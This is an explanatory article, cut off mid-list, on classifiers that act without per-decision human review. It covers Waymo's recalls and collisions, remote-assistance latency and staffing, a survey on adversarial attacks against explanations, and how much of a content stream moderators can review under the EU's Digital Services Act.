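# Classifiers that act without human review: explanations, attacks and safeguards in autonomous driving and content filtering

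## Classifiers that act before a person can check them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a category. The input can be a camera image, a sentence or a card payment, and there may be only two categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". Modern classifiers usually learn the task from examples. Engineers give a neural network many inputs together with the right answers and adjust its internal weights until its outputs match those answers. In many workplaces, a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. A radiologist examines the scan as well as the program's label, and a loan officer can overrule a recommended refusal. In other settings, the output takes effect immediately, and people discover mistakes only afterwards, if at all.

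Self-driving cars act on classifications before a person can check them. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones, according to WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car's software receives a closure sign as a patch of pixels in a moving image and has to classify it before the car reaches the ramp. At 65 miles an hour, the car covers about 29 metres every second. Seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board approved a recall of 3,871 vehicles, as Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*. In November, California barred Waymo from its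 freeways, and the company issued a further recall over closed lanes and manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

In its June filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. The second is a planning fault, not a misclassification, so a perfect sign classifier would not have fixed it. One rider, Elliot Slade, told CBS that there were construction signs and lights ahead as his car sped up. He and his fiancée could see the problem but had no part in the car's decision.

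Content filtering works quite differently. When somebody uploads a post to a platform, a classifier computes how likely it is to contain, say, a threat or a fraudulent offer. If the result is high enough, the platform's software hides the post and notifies the author. A moderator could read any single post, think about it and perhaps ask a colleague, but the platform cannot arrange this for every post. Card-fraud screening, spam filtering and network intrusion detection also act automatically on more cases than people could read.

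*Per-decision review* means that a person checks an individual prediction before it takes effect. In an *unreviewed deployment*, predictions take effect without that check because there is too little time or there are too many predictions.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier of this kind usually first gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a *threshold* *t*, and the system acts when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. The score is not necessarily a true probability, so a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine in ten posts with that score break the rules.

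A *false positive* is an action against something harmless, such as removing a permitted post or braking hard for a sign that is not there. A *false negative* is a failure to detect what the classifier should detect. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break its rules. At the chosen threshold, the classifier catches 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 990,000 harmless posts. The platform then removes 8,000 posts rightly and 4,950 wrongly, and 2,000 violations stay up. Nearly four removals in ten are mistakes, even though the classifier is right about 99.5 per cent of harmless posts, because harmless posts are so much more common than violations.

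Sign recognition has more than two categories, and the software typically picks the one with the highest score. If it classifies a closure sign as a speed limit sign, the error is both a false negative for closures and a false positive for speed limits.

### Explanations

A neural network that misreads a sign outputs a category and a score but no reason, and nobody can read the reason directly from its millions of weights. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining outputs after the fact, as well as models that are easier to understand from the start. *Adversarial Attacks in Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey by Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, computer scientists at the University of the Basque Country, divides explanations by scope. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves in general, for instance by approximating it with a simpler model. A *local explanation*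 describes why the model gave one particular output, and it can take several forms.

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's prediction. Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing heat maps, works on networks that turn an image into a stack of coarse maps, each marking where some learned pattern occurs. It measures how strongly the predicted category's score responds to each map and averages that response into one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only the regions that raised the score remain. A heat map of a misread closure sign might highlight the post behind the sign, but it would not show an engineer what the network detected there, a limitation that Vadillo and colleagues also note.

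Explanation by prototype shows examples similar to the input. One version retrieves the three training images from the predicted category whose internal representations are closest to that of the new image, so that a person can judge how similar they are. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been higher, or the post would have stayed up without its last sentence. Other explanations give written reasons in ordinary language, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" AlgorithmWatch uses that example in *“Explainable AI” doesn't work for online services*, which mainly argues that users cannot trust such reasons.

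### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Let *f*(*x*) be the category that the model *f* assigns to *x*. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong category *y* and looks for an altered input *x′* such that

*f*(*x′*) = *y* and ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The second condition keeps the alteration small. In the survey's own demonstrations, no pixel value may change by more than *ε*. An attacker who knows the model's weights can find such an input by repeating three steps: compute whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the chosen wrong category more likely, change every value slightly in that direction, and undo any change beyond the limit. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong category will do.

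Vadillo and colleagues require in their definition that people cannot notice the change. That requirement made sense in image recognition research, where researchers were surprised that identical-looking pictures could receive different labels. It is less clearly needed when nobody looks at the input, and the broader definition above omits it. An attack that produces a false negative is an *evasion*, as when a spammer rewrites a message until the filter lets it through. An *induced false positive* makes the classifier act against something harmless.

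### Having a person in the loop, or on it

A *human in the loop* must approve a prediction before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can step in. Examples of a human on the loop are a test driver behind the wheel of a self-driving car and a moderator who follows a running list of automatic removals and can reverse them.

Organisations do not always use the words this strictly. Commenting on a checklist for human intervention by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, the law firm DLA Piper warns that a governance document may describe a person as "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person limited time. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, summarises an earlier EDPS briefing on related misconceptions. These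 include the beliefs that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises it and that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. According to the summary, most systems cannot judge their own limits well enough to do so. Describing a person as "in the loop" is therefore poor evidence of review. Better evidence is whether that person had a real chance to stop the prediction before it took effect.

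### Why review fails

Sometimes there is too little time for a person to check even one decision. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 miles an hour to under six before contact. If that account is right, the classifier made no error that a reviewer could have corrected. But at 17 miles an hour a car travels 7.6 metres in a second, so if a person had taken one second to confirm "child" before the brakes engaged, the car would have travelled that distance without braking. Hiring more reviewers does not help, because the delay occurs even when one attentive person is assigned to a single decision.

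A quick human look may also be less reliable than it seems. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports that image alterations that fooled many different vision models also influenced how people classified the images when they had limited time to look. This is evidence against treating a hurried look as a wholly independent check on the machine, but the experiment used still images, so it gives no error rate for people watching a road.

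Other systems make too many decisions for people to check them all, although there would be time to check any single one. An operator can partly relieve the problem by hiring reviewers or by sending them only some of the cases.

The third obstacle is that some decisions have consequences nobody can undo. Unlike the other two, it doesn't prevent review, but it means that a later review cannot repair the harm. When an operator can easily reverse a decision, reviewing it the next day is a tolerable substitute for reviewing it beforehand. In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 occasions on which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, including one when a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Engineers can study the recording of such an event and change the software before the next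 one, but this would not have helped the student if the car had hit them.

In driving, the main problems are that there is too little time to check decisions and that the harm cannot be undone. The number of decisions is also large, but this matters less, because even a person assigned to watch each car would be too slow for many of them. In filtering, the main problem is the number of decisions. A platform can usually restore a post it removed by mistake, but the author loses some hours or days of audience, which can make a post useless if it announces a meeting that night. Missed violations are harder to repair, because removing a threat or a fraudulent offer does not help people who have already seen it.

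These differences make it harder to apply a principle that regulators favour. The EDPS (2026) checklist calls for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where the risk to people is high. The checklist covers automated decisions in the processing of personal data, not steering. If the same principle applied to driving, it would require the most oversight where checking each decision is least feasible, so the oversight would have to take a form other than approving each prediction.

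### The claim about explanations and attackers

In their survey, Vadillo and colleagues place autonomous driving and content filtering in the first of eight scenarios. It covers tasks in which the user cannot control the implications of the model's decisions, or in which there is no time for human supervision. Since people cannot thoroughly evaluate each possible prediction in these tasks, they conclude that explanations "are not of practical use in such cases". From this they infer that "the main (or only) goal of an adversary is to produce an incorrect output". They made the claim in a 2021 preprint, revised in 2023, and kept the wording in the 2025 journal version. They restrict it to the system in operation, and accept that a developer may want explanations of a self-driving car's decisions for debugging.

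If a person will see the classifier's explanation, the attacker may need to control it as well as the label, because an explanation that points at the wrong part of the picture could reveal the attack. In the notation above, this adds the condition *A*(*x′*) = *m*, where *A*(*x′*) is the explanation that accompanies the altered input and *m* is an explanation the attacker has chosen. If nobody sees explanations, the attacker doesn't need this condition, and the attack becomes an ordinary search for a wrong label.

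People cannot evaluate every prediction a content filter makes, but they may still evaluate some, and a moderator can read the explanation for any post that reaches them. When a car is about to take a closed ramp, there may be no time for anyone to evaluate even that one prediction. Whether a person can intervene may well differ between filtering and driving, which the survey treats as one case, and between decisions by the same car.

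The purpose of an explanation is also an open question. The author of a removed post reads the reason afterwards, and may act on it while the filter is still running. A lack of time for review makes an explanation useless in practice only if its sole purpose is to help somebody accept or reject a prediction before it takes effect.

Attackers may want different kinds of incorrect output. A spammer needs a false negative, while someone else may want a rival's harmless post taken down, and a defence against one may do little against the other. If people read explanations after the classifier has acted, an attacker who hopes to stay undetected, or to keep a wrongful removal from being reversed, has a reason to care about the explanations too.

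## Working out whether a person can intervene in a driving decision

A person can intervene in a driving decision only if the intervention takes effect before the car reaches the hazard. If the hazard is at distance *d* and the car is travelling at speed *v*, the time available is *d*/*v*. The time needed, *T*, is a sum:

*T* = notice + transmit + understand + decide + transmit back + act.

A person can intervene when *d*/*v* > *T*. Either the person or the car's software may notice the need to intervene. The transmission terms apply when the person is outside the car, because the car then has to send its camera images over a mobile network and wait for a reply. The time for acting includes the time the car needs to slow down or turn after it receives the command.

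Take a car travelling at 17 miles an hour, or 7.6 metres a second, and suppose that a hazard appears 10 metres ahead. (The 10 metres is an assumption for the sake of the example.) The car will reach the hazard in 1.3 seconds. Braking uses up part of that time. If the car brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the time left for everything that comes before braking is

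*d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*).

With *a* at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible value for hard braking on a dry road, the second term is 0.54 seconds. That leaves 0.77 seconds to notice the hazard, exchange messages, understand the scene and decide.

The best public figures on how long remote help takes come from company letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he asked seven companies about the staff who assist their driverless vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave no delay for Aurora's driverless trucks, but wrote that a truck whose request went unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo reported a median one-way delay, or *latency*, of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad, and also published these figures in *Advice, not control*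 (2026).

If the delay is the same in both directions, a US agent in the example has 0.47 seconds left to understand the picture and choose a response, and an agent abroad has 0.27 seconds. Neither is realistic, since the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" according to Waymo's letter to Markey, including both transmissions and the agent's work. The network delay is therefore a small part of the total, and a faster connection would not make remote braking possible in this example.

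The formula also gives the shortest distance at which the car could still stop after waiting for a remote answer. The table below assumes three seconds for "a matter of seconds" and uses the same braking rate as before.

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 seconds | Braking distance | Shortest workable distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 23 m | 4 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 47 m | 17 m | 64 m |
| 65 mph | 87 m | 60 m | 147 m |

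A remote person might have time to help when the car's sensors pick up a stalled lorry 200 metres away on a straight freeway, but not when a child steps out from between parked cars. If the car has already stopped in a safe place, the person can take as long as the drivers behind will tolerate.

A remote person who only answers requests can intervene only if the car sends one. If a classifier misreads a closure sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence, nothing prompts the car to send a request, and the remote person has no part in the decision.

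### A person in the driving seat

A driver behind the wheel doesn't need a network, so both transmission terms are zero. The other terms are longer than for someone already steering, because the driver may have to look up, work out what is happening and put their hands back on the wheel. Researchers call the total the *takeover time* and usually measure it from the moment the car signals the driver to take over, or the hazard appears, until the driver acts.

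Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automation, many of them in driving simulators. Most of the average times were a few seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning included a sound or vibration rather than only a light or message. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing another visual task. A participant who has just practised a takeover and expects another is probably quicker than a commuter who has had months of uneventful driving, so these averages may understate how long real drivers take.

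In the 10-metre example, a takeover time of three seconds fails the test. A one-second reaction also fails, even from a driver who is already watching the road with a foot over the brake. The car would travel 7.6 metres before it began to brake and would still hit the hazard, but at about 11 miles an hour instead of 17. A late intervention can therefore reduce the harm even when it cannot prevent the collision, provided that the person can act directly on the brakes.

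Drivers have a harder job when the car does not alert them. They have to notice the classifier's mistake themselves, and people are bad at keeping watch when little happens. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A car that rarely makes mistakes gives its driver a similar task, and improving the classifier makes the mistakes rarer still. A test driver, who is on the loop, therefore offers less protection than the time budget alone would suggest.

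A robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat lacks even this protection. Its passengers may see a mistake coming, as Elliot Slade did in Phoenix, but they cannot act on it.

### Remote assistance

Most driverless services instead rely on *remote assistance*, in which people at a distance respond to requests from a vehicle's software without driving the vehicle. Waymo told Markey that its software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the system assigns the request to any free agent with the right certification. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software continues to drive while it waits for an answer, and it may reject the agent's advice. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

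Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests. They avoid the tedium of Mackworth's dial, but the software alone must detect when a car needs help. Waymo states that remote assistance has no part in real-time collision avoidance. The other companies describe similar arrangements, and Motional adds that most of its exchanges happen while the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. The companies have in effect accepted the result of the time-budget test and use people where the car can wait.

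Tesla allows its remote staff more control than the others. As a last resort, they may drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but told Markey it had never used the tool outside training.

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff compared the letters and asked follow-up questions for their report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delays in the table below come from that report.

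| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, where published |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | not given | not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | not given | not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Markey's office treats this spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety limit. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard establishes what delay is dangerous for remote *assistance*. Zoox replied that its staff do not need to respond in time to avoid a collision, and that its robotaxi would not follow advice that conflicted with what its sensors showed. Waymo argued that distance across the network matters more than physical distance, since its two US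 centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office countered that the delay to Waymo's staff abroad is still two-thirds longer.

This dispute is over a fraction of a second, and the whole process of intervening takes seconds. Latency would matter a lot if a remote person had to steer, as Tesla's remote staff occasionally may. It matters less when a stationary car sends a question about an unchanging scene. It could still matter if the car keeps moving while it waits, because the remote agent's picture is always slightly out of date.

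Markey's complaint about secrecy is more serious. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number was "not material" to judging its software, partly because the software resolves so many requests alone. That is a fair objection to using the number as a measure of autonomy, but judging whether there are enough agents requires knowing the number of requests, how long each takes and how sharply demand can rise.

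Waymo did disclose that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. The figures date from February 2026, when Waymo provided more than 400,000 trips a week. By November it was providing over half a million, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Waymo expects requests to grow more slowly than mileage because its software needs less help per mile than it used to. Motional offered a little evidence of similar progress. In 2022 about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now, although the total number of requests may not have fallen.

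About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Markey criticised the company for accepting a Philippine driving licence instead of a US one. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to a collision, for a team in the United States. It also cited a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, which found that its practices followed the industry's own guidance on remote assistance. The audit covered training and procedures, and neither Waymo's letter nor the others give a rate of wrong answers.

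### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to the NTSB, the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at an intersection, walked towards its front and crossed the road quickly between it and the SUV ahead. Motor1's report of the same collision described that SUV as double-parked.

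The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles an hour. It braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved only after the collision. The agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

In its account, the NTSB neither confirms nor disputes Waymo's figure of under six miles an hour at contact. At the braking rate assumed earlier, slowing from 17 to six miles an hour takes 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. Suppose the software had instead messaged an agent in Michigan and waited for a reply before braking. Even if the agent had answered instantly, the 0.3 seconds of transmission would have used up 2.3 of those metres, and the car would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour. A real agent would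 also have needed time to look at the picture, so the car would have hit her before it began to brake.

However, people could have influenced the car's speed as it approached. The collision happened in a 25-mile-an-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour school zone. If Waymo's impact speed is right, a car going 15 and braking from the same point would have stopped before it reached her. This holds for any constant braking rate, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and 17² − 6² is larger than 15². The conclusion also assumes that the girl would have been in the same place, which nobody can know.

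NHTSA is investigating this earlier decision by examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. It is also investigating Waymo's response after the impact. Engineers can decide how fast a car should pass a row of waiting vehicles outside a school weeks in advance, after consulting anyone they choose. A person can therefore help set the rules under which the car drives, even though the time-budget test rules out human intervention in the decision to brake.

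### The school bus in Austin

In Austin, a person had time to intervene but gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, which happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph speed limit. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped first.

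Three other vehicles had already passed the bus when the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passed before the agent, who was in Novi, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the vehicle behind it, but nobody was hurt.

This was per-decision review in an automated car, because the vehicle stopped and moved off only after a person had examined the particular case and answered. Vadillo and colleagues list autonomous driving among the tasks in which people cannot evaluate each prediction. That is correct for the case of the girl in Santa Monica, but in Austin the same company's software waited long enough for someone to evaluate the decision.

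Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB's account makes both unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, so the questions about Waymo's staff in the Philippines do not apply. A delay of a fraction of a second cannot explain the agent's answer if the bus was signalling throughout, and its stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Other possibilities include a poor view of the bus, a badly designed screen, pressure to answer quickly and carelessness. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, which could conflict, but nothing published shows that haste was the cause here. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause.

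Markey's third question, why the car followed unsafe guidance, is harder for the companies to answer. Each had assured him that its software would disregard dangerous advice. That is most believable when an agent suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, because the car then has its own evidence against the suggestion. In Austin, the car asked about a fact that its software had not established with enough confidence. Software that relies on a person to resolve such a doubt has little basis for overruling a wrong answer. It could have kept the car stationary because its first guess was a school bus, but then the answer "No" would never have had any effect.

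The incident is also one of a longer series with more than one cause. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles over school buses, and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that stopped them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that became widespread in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to clear the road. This was a planning fault, like one of the two causes of the construction-zone recall.

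Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, found the fault in October and finished updating the cars on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. Before filing the recall, Waymo said it was confident the updates would solve the problem, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The Oltorf Street incident came eight weeks after the last update, and two days later the Austin school district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

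On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority pursues it. NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. If a substantial share did, changing the software alone would not have prevented them.

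### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood waiting for answers, which added to the congestion.

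According to a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 p.m., and any that asked for confirmation at an intersection waited until an agent had dealt with the request. Waymo later told Markey that its software settles most of its own questions before an agent answers. These accounts can both be true, since a car may continue past an unusual obstacle while it waits for advice but stay stopped at an intersection. How long the stopped cars blocked the road depended on the length of the queue for an agent.

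A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than agents can finish them. If each of *c* agents needs *s* seconds per request, together they can handle at most *c*/*s* requests a second. In normal traffic, cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, so the total is fairly steady. Suppose each of 829 cars independently has a one per cent chance of needing an agent at any moment. On average about eight cars will need one, with a standard deviation of about three, so 20 agents would almost always be enough. In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because hundreds of cars meet the same unusual situation within the same hour. An operator that staffs for normal days will therefore have too few agents during a city-wide failure.

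Waymo's published figures don't quite explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request, spread evenly over the 11 hours, there would have been about 11 requests a minute, which would have occupied only 11 agents at a full minute each. Either the requests must have been far more concentrated, or cars sent repeated requests, or the answers took much longer than usual. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some requests or replies may have been slow to arrive. Waymo has not published the numbers needed to distinguish between these explanations. At a hearing before the commission in January, it also did not say how many of its vehicles had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

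Waymo's representative told the commission that the stopped cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its account of a city hearing, counts at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo was also slow to answer its telephone line for emergency crews, so they had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars.

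Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the backlog, but the software's design also contributed, because it made an ordinary manoeuvre depend on a reply from a limited number of people. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

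More agents would shorten the queue but might not clear the streets proportionally faster. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, so somebody may have had to free particular cars before others could move. If each request goes separately to the next free agent, no one is responsible for working out the right order. Waymo could also reduce the number of requests by letting its cars cross dark signals without confirmation more often. People would then review fewer of those crossings, and the cars would have to make more of the decisions correctly on their own.

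## Working out how much of a content stream people can review

During the San Francisco blackout, questions reached Waymo's remote agents faster than they could answer them. Content moderators are in that position every day, and the shortfall is easy to estimate. If *N* items arrive each day, a reviewer spends *s* seconds on each, and each reviewer works *W* seconds a day, then the number of reviewers needed to read everything is

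*R* = *N* × *s* / *W*.

Suppose a platform receives 100 million items a day and each takes 30 seconds to review. A reviewer who spends six hours a day reviewing can get through 720 items, so the platform would need about 139,000 reviewers to cover the whole stream. A staff of 1,000 would review 720,000 items a day, or 0.72 per cent of the stream.

These figures assume that everyone works seven days a week. With a five-day week, the platform needs about 194,000 people. Faster reviewing helps only a little, because even at ten seconds an item, 1,000 reviewers would see only 2.2 per cent of the stream.

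Video takes longer to review. YouTube has said for years that its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or more than 720,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once at normal speed would take at least 120,000 people working six hours a day each. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) says that YouTube counted 6,024 moderators in its report to the EU for the second half of 2025. If those moderators spent their six hours only on new videos, they would see about 5 per cent of the footage.

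### Decisions that platforms report to the EU

Platforms rarely publish how many items they screen, but in the EU they have to disclose the ones they act against. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform that restricts a user's content to explain the decision in a *statement of reasons* and send a copy to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026 the database's front page showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day, with 43 per cent of decisions fully automated.

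Most of those decisions are not about social media posts. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Maynard's blog post about building a dashboard of DSA data, reports that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost entirely about product listings. The 43 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how Facebook or TikTok works.

Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million statements for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. At 30 seconds each, about 4,800 people working every day could read them all, or 6,700 people working five days a week. YouTube alone reported a similar number of moderators.

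A filter leaves up too many items for people to check them all, but in the EU it takes down few enough that they could. Vadillo and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases when they say that people cannot evaluate each prediction. Checking every removal would still be expensive, because the platforms would need several thousand people with the right languages to do nothing else. Thirty seconds per item would also be too short for many videos, and harmful posts would stay up until someone approved their removal.

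The estimate is rough because the database is incomplete. Each platform also publishes its own totals in a report, and the two sources should agree. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
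| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

X has filed statements only about illegal content, which is why its entry is missing. The platforms' own totals add up to 794 million actions, or 4.3 million a day. Reading that many would take about 6,000 people working every day, so the gaps in the database do not change the conclusion about removals.

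### What "automated" means in these figures

The automated shares are harder to interpret than the counts. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists separate database fields for whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision, so a platform can report that software found a post and a person ruled on it. A platform can also describe a decision as "partially" automated. Trujillo and colleagues ask for clearer definitions because platforms interpret the terms differently.

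In the database, TikTok marked 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta, which owns both, described extensive automated moderation in its separate reports. The database therefore does not show that a person approves every removal on Facebook. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation, yet it made practically all of them on the day the content was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible without automation. YouTube's two counts of advertisements agree closely, but its report gives a much higher automated share than its database entries do.

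Even with a shared definition, these figures would be shares of the actions taken, not of the posts examined. If software scores 100 million posts and people approve all 100,000 removals it proposes, the platform can truthfully report that none of its removals were fully automated, even though the software alone decided to leave the other 99.9 million posts up.

The totals also depend on what a platform looks for, so they can stay steady even when the filters' work changes a lot. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) reports that the same eight platforms filed 353 million records in the database's first 100 days, in 2023. That is 3.5 million a day, almost the same rate as in late 2025. Between those two periods, in January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on severe violations such as drugs and terrorism, and that it would review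 milder ones only after a user complained, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*.

Platforms must also report how accurate their automated systems are. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and *recall* is the share of all violations that the system catches. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6 per cent and a recall of 93.8 per cent, while Facebook reported 96 and 52 per cent. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for user content and 99.96 per cent for advertisements. Taken literally, 0.15 per cent would mean that YouTube's software misses almost every violation in users' videos, so YouTube probably calculated recall differently from TikTok.

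Recall is difficult to measure because the platform has to estimate how many violations nobody flagged. Platforms usually have people check a random sample of the posts that the filter left up. Checking ten thousand posts at 30 seconds each would take 14 reviewers one day, so a platform can estimate its error rate even when it cannot review the whole stream.

### How a post reaches a human reviewer

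Classifiers parse posts and determine "what should be left up, taken down or sent for human review", according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions. Platforms arrange this work in different ways, but a system that includes a language model might have four steps.

1. **Matching against known material.** The software compares each upload with images and videos that people have already judged. It computes a *perceptual hash*, a string of bits that summarises how a picture looks. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes only a few of the bits, so the software treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in fewer than a set number of places. One person's decision can then remove thousands of copies, but this method cannot find anything new.

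2. **A classifier.** A neural network scores everything that remains. The platform removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores and passes on the ones in between.

3. **A language model applying a written policy.** The model receives the post together with the text of the rule and answers whether the post breaks it. An ordinary classifier learns a rule from labelled examples, so engineers need new examples when the rule changes. With a language model, they can often just edit the text. The model uses far more computation per post, which is a reason to reserve it for doubtful cases.

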